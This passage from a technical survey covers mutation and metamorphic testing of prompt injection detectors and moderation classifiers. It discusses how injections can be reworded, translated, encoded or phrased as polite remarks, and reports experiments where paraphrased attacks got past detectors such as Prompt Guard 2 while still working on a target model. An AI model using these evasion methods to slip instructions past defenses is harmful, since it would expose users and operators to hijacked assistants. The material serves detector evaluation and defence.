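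The relation for detectors is of this kind, because nothing in the way a classifier learns guarantees that it will give two wordings of a request the same verdict. A genuine violation therefore shows that the detector doesn't do what its users need, but it doesn't identify a line of code to correct. Terragni makes a similar point about language models, where the cause may lie in billions of learned parameters and the fix may be further training.

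### Why detectors are an unusual case

In the sine example, the tester doesn't know either correct output. But the seed in a detector test usually comes from a benchmark, where it is already labelled as an attack. If the mutant contains the same request, it is also an attack, so the tester knows the correct verdict for both texts and can check each separately.

For detectors, the method therefore mainly extends existing labels to new texts. A tester who makes 10 mutants of each of 200 labelled attacks gets 2,000 more labelled attacks without labelling them by hand. Having labels also removes two weaknesses of ordinary metamorphic testing, because the tester can see which verdict is wrong when a seed and its mutant get different verdicts, and a detector that misses both no longer passes. But the method works only if each mutant keeps its seed's label.

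Comparing the two verdicts still shows what rewording changed. In the invented results above, the detector missed 8 of the 100 seeds and 17 of the 100 mutants. Pair by pair, rewording caused the detector to miss 12 attacks it had caught and to catch 3 it had missed. It missed the other 5 in both wordings, so the original wording alone doesn't explain those misses.

This use is close to the original purpose of the 1998 report, which was to learn more from tests that a program had already passed. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a program correctly solves three equations with three unknowns, and substituting the solution back into the equations confirms it. If the tester swaps the second and third equations, which cannot affect the solution, the program reports that none exists. The program had a fault in how it chose the next equation to use, but the fault did not affect the result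 in the original order. Similarly, rewording a seed can reveal that a detector caught it only because of a trigger word.

The oracle problem returns when a tester takes seeds from an application's own unlabelled traffic. The tester can then check only invariance. If the detector flags a message but not a faithful rewording of it, one of the verdicts is wrong, and someone has to read the message to find out which.

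## Different meanings of mutation in testing

In software testing, "mutation" usually means changing a program to find out how good its tests are. It can also mean changing the program's input, for example by rewording an attack. Language model researchers use the word in both ways, so a figure such as "80% of mutants caught" may measure how good a set of tests is or how good a detector is.

### Changing the program

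DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, proposed planting small faults in a program to see whether its tests notice them. The tester makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the existing tests on every copy. These copies are called program mutants. If a test gives a different result on a program mutant than on the original, the test "kills" it. The test suite's grade is its mutation score:

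mutation score = program mutants killed / (all program mutants − equivalent program mutants)

An equivalent program mutant behaves exactly like the original on every input, even though its code is different. As an example, take a program that returns the larger of two numbers:

if a > b, return a; otherwise, return b

| Version | Output for 3 and 5 | Output for 5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 5 |
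| ">" becomes "<" | 3 | 3 |
| Always returns b | 5 | 3 |
| ">" becomes "≥" | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the only test checks that 3 and 5 give 5. It kills the "<" version but not the version that always returns b, so the mutation score is 1 out of 2, or 50%. From the surviving version, the tester can see the need for a test where the first number is larger. Adding a test with 5 and 3 raises the score to 100%.

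The "≥" version is equivalent to the original, so no test can kill it. It takes a different path only when the two numbers are equal, and then returning a or b makes no difference. A tester who doesn't realise this will calculate a score of 2 out of 3, or 67%, and may waste time looking for a test that doesn't exist.

*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between 4% and 39% of program mutants are equivalent. This wide range makes uncorrected mutation scores hard to interpret. A suite that kills 60% of all program mutants has killed almost every one it could if 39% are equivalent, but has missed more than a third of the non-equivalent mutants if only 4% are equivalent.

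No algorithm can identify every equivalent program mutant, because deciding whether two programs always behave alike is undecidable in general. Shu and colleagues compared several partial solutions on 3,302 pairs of Java programs and 1,088 pairs of C programs, and fine-tuned language models were the most accurate. The best of these models took about 0.04 seconds on Java code, compared with 2.35 seconds for the best compiler-based method.

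A program mutant that a test has killed doesn't need to be checked for equivalence, because the failed test proves that it behaves differently from the original program. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a tool that shows engineers only tests that have killed a mutant, so equivalent mutants use computing time but none of the engineers' time.

A high mutation score is useful only if tests that catch planted faults also catch real ones. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) examined two assumptions on which this depends. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write code that is correct or close to correct. The coupling effect is that tests that catch simple faults also catch more complex ones.

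They proved a version of the coupling effect for decision tables, simple programs that list which actions to take under which conditions. A table with 20 yes-or-no conditions and 10 rules has more than a million possible inputs, but at most 400 tests are needed to distinguish it from every other table with the same conditions and actions. The proof assumes, among other things, that no two rules lead to the same actions, and the result can fail without that assumption. In their counterexample, eight tests killed every non-equivalent program mutant of one table but could not distinguish it from another table that behaved differently.

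Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, cite experimental studies of ordinary programs in which the mutation score was a useful guide to how well tests detected real faults.

### Changing an AI agent to grade its tests

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies program mutation to AI agents, treating the agent's prompt, tools, language model and the logic that controls its steps as the program. It defines 12 kinds of change, such as deleting an instruction from the prompt, removing a tool or substituting another model. The resulting score grades the developer's tests of the agent. Three of the 12 are closer to input changes because they alter the context the agent receives, for example by adding irrelevant documents.

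An agent's output may vary between runs, so a single different output doesn't show that a change had any effect. Bhardwaj therefore runs each version repeatedly. A program mutant counts as killed if the overall verdict (pass, fail or inconclusive) changes, or if the pass rate or the pattern of outputs or steps shifts significantly.

Equivalence is also harder to judge. A good agent should behave the same after a synonym replaces one word in its prompt, so tests may be adequate even if they fail to kill this program mutant. Bhardwaj presumes that a program mutant is equivalent if a set number of trials reveals no significant difference, but acknowledges that this can exclude subtle faults and inflate the score. If the trials used the same scenarios as the test suite, this rule could exclude almost every mutant that the suite missed.

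Bhardwaj also derives a lower bound on the chance that a test suite will detect a real deterioration in the agent:

Pr[detection] ≥ τ × (1 − e^(−δ/δ₀))

In the bound, τ is the required mutation score, δ is the size of the change in behaviour, and δ₀ is a scale set by the average effect of one planted change. With τ = 0.8 and δ = δ₀, the bound is about 51%. But the result assumes the coupling effect, which Bhardwaj says has not been validated at large scale for agents. The experiments' main results cover costs, response times and the detection of changes in behaviour, but not mutation scores.

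Kahani and Bagherzadeh did measure mutation scores. They made 1,084 program mutants of ten workflows in which several agents pass work to each other. In an airline's customer-service workflow, for example, one mutant lets the agent that answers general questions change seat bookings, which the original workflow forbids. Customers can still get correct answers, so a test that checks only the answers may still pass.

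The best of three simple test suites killed 71.7% of the program mutants that changed how the agents coordinated, but only 55.9% of those that could lead to a forbidden tool call. A suite modelled on benchmarks of task success killed 56.0% and 50.3%. An exhaustive suite killed 100% of both, but only because Kahani and Bagherzadeh left out any program mutant that none of its tests could kill. The simple suites stood in for common testing styles, so a real developer's suite might do better or worse.

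The simple suites did worst on program mutants that removed a restriction on a tool, killing 19% to 28% of them. The paper attributes this to agents seldom using a tool just because it is newly permitted. But it also states that the tool remains blocked after this change, so the reason for the low score is unclear.

Applying program mutation to a prompt injection detector would mean deliberately introducing faults into the detector, such as raising its threshold too far, and checking whether the test set reveals them. The resulting score would measure how well the test set catches faults in the detector.

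### Changing the input

Fuzzing runs an unmodified program on large numbers of inputs that its developers may not have expected. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the name to a 1990 program that fed random characters to other programs. Mutation-based fuzzing alters existing inputs, called seeds. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) lists typical changes to a single bit, such as flipping it, deleting it or inserting another before it. Many fuzzers also track which parts of the code each mutated input reaches and use that to choose what to mutate next.

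These changes don't depend on what the input means. *DARWIN* (2022) notes that the mutants are therefore less likely to pass a program's initial format checks. Fuzzing still works because its simplest test oracle is a crash, and a program shouldn't crash even on nonsense. A crash oracle is of little use for testing a detector, which can give a wrong verdict without crashing. PromptFuzz, a tool for testing language models against prompt injection, is named after fuzzing but rewrites prompts instead of flipping bits.

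A fuzzing result is usually a count of bugs or the share of the code that the inputs reached. Finding no bugs doesn't show that the program is correct, since a longer run or different seeds might have found some. Researchers also use these numbers to compare fuzzers, which is difficult when each team tests different programs. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 papers and found that 61% used no standard benchmark. Of the 753 programs that the papers tested outside benchmarks, 76% appeared in only one paper. When Schloegel and colleagues tried to reproduce eight papers, they could not fully confirm the claims.

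*Mutation Analysis* (2022) proposes using program mutants to grade fuzzers. The tester plants faults in a program and counts how many the fuzzer detects. One objection is that planted faults may be too easy to detect, which is why many researchers now distrust LAVA-M, a once-popular benchmark of artificial bugs. *Mutation Analysis* argues that program mutants resemble real faults fairly well and that some are easy to detect while others are hard.

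Metamorphic testing also changes the input, but it checks whether the outputs satisfy a stated relation. The result is usually a violation rate, which is higher when the program does worse, whereas a higher mutation score means the tests are better.

| Practice | What changes | What is graded | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program mutation testing | The program | The test suite | Share of planted faults that the tests catch |
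| Mutation-based fuzzing | The input, whatever happens to its meaning | The program, or the fuzzer | Bugs found or code reached in a given run |
| Metamorphic testing | The input, under a stated relation | The program | Share of input pairs that violate the relation |

### Why attack mutants must be equivalent

An equivalent program mutant is useless because no test can kill it. A mutated attack string, by contrast, is useful only if it is equivalent to its seed in one respect, which is that it still carries the seed's injected request.

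Suppose a tester makes 100 mutants of known attacks, and 20 of them accidentally lose the request. The detector misses 8 of the other 80, which are still attacks, so its false-negative rate is 10%. If the detector correctly lets the 20 harmless texts through and the tester counts them as missed attacks, the rate appears to be 28%. If the detector flags all 20 because they still contain trigger words, the rate appears to be 8%. Faulty attack mutants can make a detector look worse or better than it is, whereas unrecognised equivalent program mutants can only lower a test suite's score.

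Attack mutants are also harder to check. A single failed test proves that a program mutant isn't equivalent, but a detector's failure to flag a mutant doesn't prove that the text is still an attack. Someone has to read the text or try it on a model. *Maatphor* (Salem, Paverd and Köpf, 2023), which compares reworded injections to malware variants made to evade antivirus software, examined the target model's output to see which variants worked. The standard for equivalence is also less exact. Two programs are equivalent if they behave the same on every input, but whether two texts make the same request can be a matter of judgment.

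*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses mutation to detect attacks. It makes several mutants of each incoming text or image, for example eight, and runs them all on the target model. If the responses differ by more than a threshold, it flags the input. The reasoning is that many attacks rely on carefully crafted wording, so a small change often stops them from working, while the answer to an ordinary question stays much the same. JailGuard therefore treats inconsistent outputs as evidence that the input is an attack, whereas metamorphic testing treats them as evidence of a fault in the program.

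JailGuard classified 86.1% of text inputs and 82.9% of image inputs correctly on a dataset with 15 types of attack. These figures don't show how other detectors handle reworded attacks. But JailGuard's success suggests that a tester who changes attacks at random will produce many mutants that no longer work. The number probably depends on the type of attack. The dataset includes jailbreaks that a computer search assembled piece by piece, and these may break more easily than an injection written in ordinary sentences.

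## What must stay the same when an attack is reworded

A mutated attack is a fair test of a detector only if it is still an attack. Mutations are usually required to be "meaning-preserving", but that phrase can refer to three standards. The mutant may have to preserve the seed's literal meaning, the action it requests from the model, or its effect on the model. A change can meet one standard and fail another, so the choice of standard affects how many violations a test reports.

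### Three standards of preservation

Damianakis and Psounis distinguish an injection's request, delivery and construction. The request is the behaviour the attacker wants. The delivery is how the text reaches the model, for example in a user message or a web page. The construction is how the attacker builds the text around the request. It has six parts: the instruction, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason for complying, the situation the model is supposedly in, and the form of the response.

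In the running example, an attacker wants an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. The attacker could make the same request by writing a plain command, claiming to be the system administrator, or telling the assistant to play a character with no rules.

Under the same-meaning standard, a mutant must convey everything its seed conveys and nothing more. The request and most of the construction must therefore stay the same, because a claim to be the administrator, for example, is part of the meaning. The mutant can differ mainly in legibility, through synonyms, another language or a code.

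Under the same-request standard, only the request has to survive:

r(x′) = r(x)

Here r(x) is the behaviour that the text x asks for. The attacker's claims about identity can come and go.

Under the same-effect standard, the mutant must also work. Let ρ(x) be the probability that a particular model, in a particular context, carries out the request in attack x. Damianakis and Psounis count an attack as successful if this probability reaches some threshold τ, so if a seed x succeeds, its mutant x′ must also have ρ(x′) ≥ τ.

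Even the request can be hard to define. Damianakis and Psounis treat an instruction to hide the action from the user as part of the request, so adding one changes the request. But they treat a trigger condition as part of the construction. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) describe an injected instruction to forward an invoice if the user wants to pay it, but not if the user wants only a summary. Under Damianakis and Psounis's rules, adding such a condition leaves the request unchanged, even though the agent is now told to act in fewer situations.

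### Four hard cases

| Change to the seed | Same meaning | Same request | Same effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Yes | Yes | Often weaker |
| Encoding that the target cannot decode | Only to a reader who can decode it | Only to a reader who can decode it | No |
| Command turned into a polite remark | No | Usually | Has to be tested |
| Same sentence moved into a long document | Yes | Yes, but it may no longer be an injection | Has to be tested |

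A good translation keeps an injection's meaning and request, but may change how well it works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a small test on an undefended version of Google's Gemini 2.0. Injections that tried to extract a passport number were translated from English into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. About 74% of them became less successful, especially the strongest, while some of the weaker ones became more successful. An automated search had picked the English wordings because they worked, so almost any change might have weakened the best of them.

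Translation can also affect the defense. In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026), 25.1% of English attacks got past the defenses, compared with 73.5% of Portuguese ones. But only 22% of the Portuguese samples were literal translations of English attack patterns, so the two groups differed in more than language. A metamorphic test would compare each English attack with its own translation. Protect AI offers ProtectAI-v2 only for English, so failing to catch a translated attack would be outside its stated scope.

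Chang and colleagues judge legibility relative to a stated reader, because a person, a detector and an agent may each understand different languages and codes. An encoded attack has no effect on a target that cannot decode it. The text still contains the request, however, so the same text could work if a more capable model replaced the target.

Turning a command into a polite remark changes what the text literally says. Damianakis and Psounis call this indirect phrasing and classify it as construction, which means the request can survive. The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that exposed data without a click used this kind of phrasing in an email that addressed its instructions to the human recipient and presented them as routine steps. The line between a remark that asks for an action and one that merely mentions it is not sharp, so two readers may disagree about a particular sentence.

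Moving a sentence into a document can change the correct verdict even though the words stay the same. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that tells its reader to send a finished report to a certain address. The agent should not obey that sentence if the user asked for a summary, but should if the user told it to do whatever the document asks. A detector that receives only the document cannot tell these cases apart, so the tester has to keep the user's task and the level of trust in the source fixed, as well as the words.

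Document length can also affect whether a detector catches an injection. Biswas found that ProtectAI-v2 gave the same instructions much lower scores inside documents, but the BIPIA inputs in that paper were short, with a median of 19 tokens and a maximum of 206. In a much longer document, an injection could fall outside the 512 tokens that the detector reads at once. The detector would then miss it because of how the application splits its input, not because the surrounding text misled the classifier.

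### From a preserved request to a required verdict

The relation for detectors says that if a seed and its mutant carry the same injected request, the detector should flag both. Written out as premises, the argument for it is:

1. The seed is a prompt injection, because an untrusted source makes a request that the operator or user would not want the model to follow.
2. The mutant makes the same request, from an equally untrusted source and during the same user task.
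3. Whether a text is an injection depends on its request and its context, not on its wording.
4. The mutant is therefore also a prompt injection.
5. A detector should flag every injection within its stated scope, including those that no longer work on the target.
6. The detector should therefore flag the mutant.

The fifth premise is the disputed one. If the reworded request is still readable but the model no longer follows it, letting the text through does no immediate harm.

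One reason to flag an injection that failed is that success varies from run to run. Suppose an injection works 10% of the time. A tester who tries it once will probably conclude that it is harmless, but an attacker who sends it in 20 emails has an 88% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Chang and colleagues therefore label an attack by what its author intended, so the label stays the same when the agent's behaviour changes.

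Labelling by success would also leave few attacks to test. Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to two public attack competitions achieved their objective. The rest would count as benign, although people wrote them as attacks.

Some tools already follow this approach. The *AgentWatcher* (2026) monitor uses a language model to look for injections and instructs it to report an injected prompt even if the agent completed the user's task correctly. Meta's labelling rule for Prompt Guard 2 likewise doesn't depend on whether an attack is likely to succeed.

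The argument against flagging failed injections is that a defense exists to prevent harm, and these injections cause none. Any flag may lead the application to drop a useful document or interrupt the user. A polite remark that no model acts on may also closely resemble ordinary correspondence, so a detector that learns to flag it could raise more false alarms. A tester who counts failed mutants as missed attacks can also make a detector look worse by weakening the attacks.

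This argument for excusing a detector's misses is convincing only if most of the missed attacks would have failed. Biswas found no sign of that in the injections before they were reworded. On one target model, 38% of the attacks missed by ProtectAI-v2 succeeded, compared with 46% of those it caught. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, the figures were 44% and 37%. The confidence intervals overlapped in both cases, so the detectors did not seem to miss mainly weaker attacks.

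What must stay the same depends on what the tester is evaluating. A developer protecting one application with a known model may care mainly about attacks that work on that model. A company that releases a detector for use with any model has more reason to want every readable injected request flagged, because it cannot know which failed attacks would succeed on other models.

### What happened when attacks were rewritten

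Biswas's rewriting experiment shows how much this choice can matter. Biswas used a language model to reword 91 injections, 13 from each of seven categories, and tested the results on two detectors and a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B. For each detector, Biswas selected the mutants that scored low on it, so the miss rates describe unfavourable wordings rather than typical paraphrases. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

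| Result, out of 91 injections | Prompt Guard 2 | ProtectAI-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds missed | 54 (59.3%) | 59 (64.8%) |
| Mutants missed | 90 (98.9%) | 79 (86.8%) |
| Seeds that worked on the target | 35 (38.5%) | 35 (38.5%) |
| Mutants that worked on the target | 14 (15.4%) | 18 (19.8%) |
| Mutants that worked and were missed | 14 (15.4%) | 15 (16.5%) |

The detectors missed more attacks after rewording, but fewer of the attacks worked. Biswas attributes both results to innocent-looking wording, which makes an attack harder to detect but also weakens its instruction to the target.

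If every mutant kept its request, the result looks very bad for both detectors under the same-request standard. The rewriting model was supposed to keep the request, but Biswas describes no separate check that it did. A mutant that failed on the target may have lost the request, or may contain it in a form the target did not act on.

This uncertainty hardly matters for Prompt Guard 2, which caught only one mutant. Even if every other failed mutant had lost its request, the detector would have missed 14 of 15 attacks, or 93%. The uncertainty matters a great deal for ProtectAI-v2, which caught 12 mutants, 9 of which did not work. If those 9 kept their requests and all the failed mutants it missed had lost theirs, it missed 15 of 27 attacks, or 56%, which is lower than its miss rate on the seeds. In the opposite case, it missed 79 of 82, or 96%. The true rate is probably between these extremes,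 but the experiment doesn't show where.

Under the same-effect standard, only the working mutants count. Prompt Guard 2 missed 14 of 14 and ProtectAI-v2 missed 15 of 18. These miss rates are still high, but they come from very few attacks.

Rewording seems to have made the detectors worse at recognising attacks while making the average attack less successful overall. Biswas reports that about one injection in six can be turned into a working attack that the detector passes, including injections that the detector already missed in their original wording. In Biswas's full set of 210 injections, which has the same mix of categories, 23% of the originals got past Prompt Guard 2 and worked on the same target. For ProtectAI-v2, it was 29%. The comparison is rough because the intervals around the rates for reworded injections run from about 9% to 23% or 24%.

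The rates also differ widely between categories. Injections meant to make the model answer in emoji always worked in their original form, and 9 of the 13 mutants aimed at ProtectAI-v2 both worked and got past it. In three other categories, where the originals had seldom worked, no mutant did both. With only 13 injections per category, these rates are imprecise. Biswas used one rewriting model and one fixed prompt, and the confidence intervals don't reflect how results might vary with other paraphrases. A stronger rewriter could preserve more of the attacks' effect, so Biswas treats the combined rates of 15% to 17% as a lower bound.

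### Why similar text may not make the same request

A tester with thousands of mutants would like to check automatically whether each one kept the seed's request. The simplest check is to search for the seed's exact words, but this can fail even when nobody has deliberately reworded the attack. Liu first labelled AgentDojo's tool outputs as injected if they contained the attack string verbatim. AgentDojo had changed the line breaks and special characters in longer strings, so this search labelled every output containing one type of attack as benign. Liu solved this by making the same tool call with and without the injection and comparing the outputs.

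Sentence embeddings offer a more flexible check. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, such that related texts tend to get similar vectors. The usual measure of how close two vectors a and b are is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. A tester could keep every mutant whose similarity to its seed exceeds a threshold.

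One or two words are often enough to reverse an instruction, while a faithful rewording can change nearly every word in it. "Close the valve before lunch" and "Do not close the valve before lunch" share five of their seven distinct words. "Shut that tap by noon" shares no words with the first instruction but asks for much the same thing.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a deployed check that was supposed to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It flagged none of the 56 meaning-changing edits, all of which scored well above its similarity threshold of 0.60. One edit, which scored 0.96, told medical staff to administer a study drug when the original told them to withhold it. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would not have solved the problem, because the check would still have accepted this edit and would have rejected some faithful rewrites, which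 scored as low as 0.87.

Some of these edits would leave an attacker's request intact. Frias counts weakening "must" to "should" as a change of meaning, which is correct under the same-meaning standard, but in an injection the weaker sentence could still ask for the same action. Changing a quantity, such as the amount of money to send, does change the request. The tester cannot use the similarity score to distinguish these two kinds of edit.

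*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) separates finding texts on the same topic from finding texts that express the same proposition. Besides negation, the second task requires noticing who does what to whom and which word a modifier applies to. A mutant that swaps the sender and the recipient of a file changes the request while keeping nearly every word. Similarity can even rise when the meaning reverses. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating one of two nearly identical sentences raised their similarity score from 0.96 to 0.98.

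Some embedding models do better. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original, the two best models ranked the paraphrase as more similar 79% to 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the best threshold depended on how many words the texts shared, so no single threshold worked well. Frias also tried a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 0.83 on the first set of texts and 0.53 on a separately written set, where 0.5 is chance. One annotator labelled both sets, which were small and contained software and clinical instructions instead of injections.

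In mutation testing, a similarity filter could also bias the selection of mutants. It favours mutants that keep most of the seed's words, including some that reverse the request, and tends to discard mutants that make the same request in different words. These discarded mutants would best show whether a detector depends on an attack's original wording.

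## Metamorphic testing of machine-learning systems

Researchers have used metamorphic relations to test many learned systems besides prompt injection detectors. Moderation systems are the most similar to these detectors because they also screen hostile text. The most carefully checked results come from tests of classifiers that compare computer programs.

### From simple classifiers to language

Early work tested simple classifiers. According to *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), Xie and colleagues defined eleven relations for k-nearest neighbours and for naive Bayes, a method that weighs an item's features as if they were independent. Testers can derive relations for such methods from the algorithm's definition, so a violation may reveal a programming mistake.

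Relations for language systems usually come from the task rather than the algorithm. For example, changing the film's title in a review should not change the sentiment a system assigns to the review, whichever algorithm it uses. The literature search in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* found no paper from before 2018 that defined relations for a language system, although the idea of metamorphic testing dates from 1998.

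The best-known early example is CheckList, a method and software tool that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*. They argued that accuracy on held-out data often overestimates how well language models perform. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes CheckList's three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test checks one behaviour with simple examples. An invariance test changes a text without changing its correct label, so the prediction should stay the same. A directional expectation test changes a text so that the label should change in a known way, as when adding "not" to "the food was good" should make the predicted sentiment more negative.

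Ribeiro and colleagues report that a team responsible for a commercial sentiment model used CheckList to find new bugs, even though the team had already tested the model extensively. In a second study, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. According to *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), the weaknesses CheckList exposed in commercial models included trouble with negation.

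Invariance tests alone can miss a model that has memorised its answers, because a model can pass them by repeating the same answer. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* therefore pairs two edits of each problem. One adds a redundant clause, so the answer must stay the same. The other changes a condition, for example by reversing a comparison, so the answer should normally change. A model that repeats a memorised answer fails this second test.

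### Altered messages in content moderation

Content moderation software resembles an injection detector because it classifies text from people who may be trying to get past it. Wang and colleagues built MTTM to test such software on abuse, spam and pornography. They wanted clearly defined changes to the text that preserve its meaning and that real users make, so they started by collecting examples.

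Wang and colleagues drew 2,000 messages at random from four public collections in English and Chinese, and three annotators read each one. By majority vote, 1,476 messages were toxic, and 121 of those looked as if the writer had deliberately altered them to avoid moderation. They sorted the alterations into eleven types and turned each into a metamorphic relation, under which software that labels the original message as toxic should also label the altered version as toxic.

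Six of the types change characters, for example by replacing a letter with a similar-looking one. Four change words, for example by writing "nite" for "night" or switching to another language. The last type adds harmless sentences around the toxic one. Similar-sounding words were the most common alteration, appearing in 36.4% of the 121 messages. Only three messages (2.5%) added harmless sentences, the type most like an indirect injection.

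MTTM generates mutants by selecting 20 words from each dataset that are common there but rare in ordinary text, and altering them wherever they occur in a seed. Two annotators rated 1,100 mutants, 100 of each type, on a scale from 1 to 5. The mutants averaged 4.51 for whether the text was toxic and 4.12 for whether a real user might have written it.

MTTM's main result is the error-finding rate:

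error-finding rate = mutants that the software labels as non-toxic / mutants generated

MTTM uses only seeds that the software already flags, so each error is a message that the software caught in its original form and missed after the change. The highest rate for Google's Perspective was 83.9%. It was 51% for Baidu, 82.5% for Huawei and 91.2% for academic models, although the detailed results put Baidu's maximum slightly higher, at 52.2%. Each figure comes from the most effective relation for that system, and other relations often found far fewer errors. These are some of the rates for abusive messages:

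| Change to the message | Google | Baidu | Huawei | Academic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-looking characters | 19.4% | 28.0% | 75.9% | 91.2% |
| Symbols inserted into words | 57.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 88.9% |
| Similar-sounding words | 73.4% | 26.8% | 77.4% | 85.6% |
| Abbreviations | 83.9% | 22.7% | 63.4% | 88.9% |
| Spaces inserted into words | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.6% |
| Harmless sentence added | 41.7% | 24.7% | 0.0% | 4.6% |

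Wang and colleagues suggest that commercial systems clean up text before classifying it, and they cite a Baidu patent for removing unusual characters. That would explain why inserted symbols and spaces had almost no effect on Baidu's and Huawei's systems. Cleaning undoes particular alterations, but it doesn't make the classifier better at recognising abuse in unfamiliar words.

Google's highest rate warrants some caution because MTTM abbreviates English words to their first letters, and a message may no longer be clearly abusive once its offensive word is reduced to an initial. The annotators' average rating covers all eleven types together, so it doesn't show whether the abbreviated messages were still toxic.

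The error-finding rate also leaves out every message that the software missed in its original form. Baidu and Huawei each received 1,515 abusive messages. Baidu flagged 985 of them and Huawei flagged 598. If each flagged message produced one mutant with similar-sounding words, Baidu caught both versions of about 721 messages (48% of the 1,515) and Huawei caught both versions of about 135 (9%). For spam, Baidu flagged 280 of 1,000 original messages, and the error-finding rate leaves out the 720 it missed.

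In *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to pictures of text. They examined 5,000 images from social media, found 240 that users had altered to avoid moderation, and derived 21 relations from those 240. Seven of the relations are each based on a single image. Error-finding rates reached 100% in tests of five commercial services and one research model. Some of these errors may have occurred because the software could not read the distorted words, rather than because it read them and judged them harmless.

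### What retraining on mutants shows

Wang and colleagues also used MTTM to improve a classifier. They trained BERT, a small language model, to detect abusive messages in English. The error-finding rates for this classifier ranged from 12.0% for added harmless sentences to 81.4% for combinations of changes. They then labelled 300 mutants that the classifier had missed as toxic, added them to the training data and retrained it. The rates fell to between 0% and 5.9%, while accuracy on the ordinary test set fell only slightly, from 91.5% to 91.2%.

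The classifier was therefore capable of catching most of these mutants and had only lacked suitable training examples. A developer could make the same improvement with little effort. But the retraining and the second test used the same eleven kinds of change, so the low rates don't show how the classifier would handle a new kind. To find out, the tester would have to leave one kind out of training and test on it.

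All 300 added messages were toxic, so the classifier may have learned to treat odd spelling as evidence of abuse, and the ordinary test set might not reveal this. A harmless message with the same odd spelling could then cause a false alarm, much as trigger words do in injection detectors. A fair test of retraining on mutants would therefore alter some harmless messages too and check that the classifier still labels them harmless.

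### Relations for general-purpose language models

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* collected relations from earlier work and tested how useful they are. A search of 1,024 papers found 44 that stated relations for language systems, and these yielded 191 different relations covering 24 tasks. Under most of the relations, the output should stay the same. The roughly 560,000 tests mentioned earlier used 36 of these relations, three models released in 2023 and 2024, and four tasks, including question answering and sentiment analysis.

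Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) describe the software for these tests in *LLMORPH*. A tester supplies a model, a task, a list of relations and some unlabelled texts. The software makes the mutants with simple functions or a language model and reports any violations. In one example, the question was what features glaciers form, and the passage gave "cirque" as the name of the area where a glacier forms. The passage didn't contain the answer, and GPT-4o correctly replied "unknown", but it answered "cirque" when LLMORPH added random spaces to the text.

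On average, 18% of the tests produced a violation. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama 3 and 21% for Hermes 2. It varied much more between relations, from 0% to 80%, partly because some relations are stricter than others. One relation with almost no violations requires that if one sentence implies a second and the second implies a third, the model must not say that the first contradicts the third. This relation excludes only one of three possible answers, so the model can be wrong and still satisfy it.

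About 38% of the violations that the researchers checked by hand were false alarms, and Cho and colleagues report a range of 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. Testing a detector avoids the false alarms that come from differently worded answers, because a detector outputs only "attack" or "benign".

The seeds came from datasets with known answers, so the study could compare metamorphic testing with ordinary scoring. The approximate shares of all tests were:

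| Model's answer to the seed | Relation holds | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53% | 11% |
| Wrong | 27% | 10% |

The model answered the seed incorrectly in about 37% of the tests, but only 10% of all tests had both a wrong seed answer and a violation. Metamorphic testing without labels would therefore have missed almost three-quarters of the wrong answers.

Mutation could add something to the benchmark only in the 11% of tests with a correct seed answer and a violation, because an ordinary test would have counted these as successes. If about 62% of these violations were real, as in the manual check, roughly 7% of all tests exposed an error that the original question did not. This estimate is rough because the manual check sampled every combination of model, task and relation equally, regardless of how many violations each had produced.

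Random variation between runs explains some of the violations. The researchers reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Of these, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten. Some decline was to be expected, since they reran only tests that had already failed once. A small detector with fixed weights normally gives the same score each time, so this variation mostly affects tests of whole agents and of language models used as judges.

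### Choosing which words to change

MTTM alters the same list of words for every system it tests. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* first looks for the words a particular model relies on. The study tested four small classifiers, with original accuracies from 83% to 96%, on film reviews, news articles and reports from software users.

The most effective method of finding influential words was occlusion, which hides one word at a time and measures how much the model's score for its prediction falls:

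importance of word w = score for the full text − score with w hidden

A language model then weakens the most important word, for example by changing "superb" to "good", or adds a distracting word. Occlusion needs only the classifier's scores, so a tester could also use it on a detector that returns a score, without access to its internal workings.

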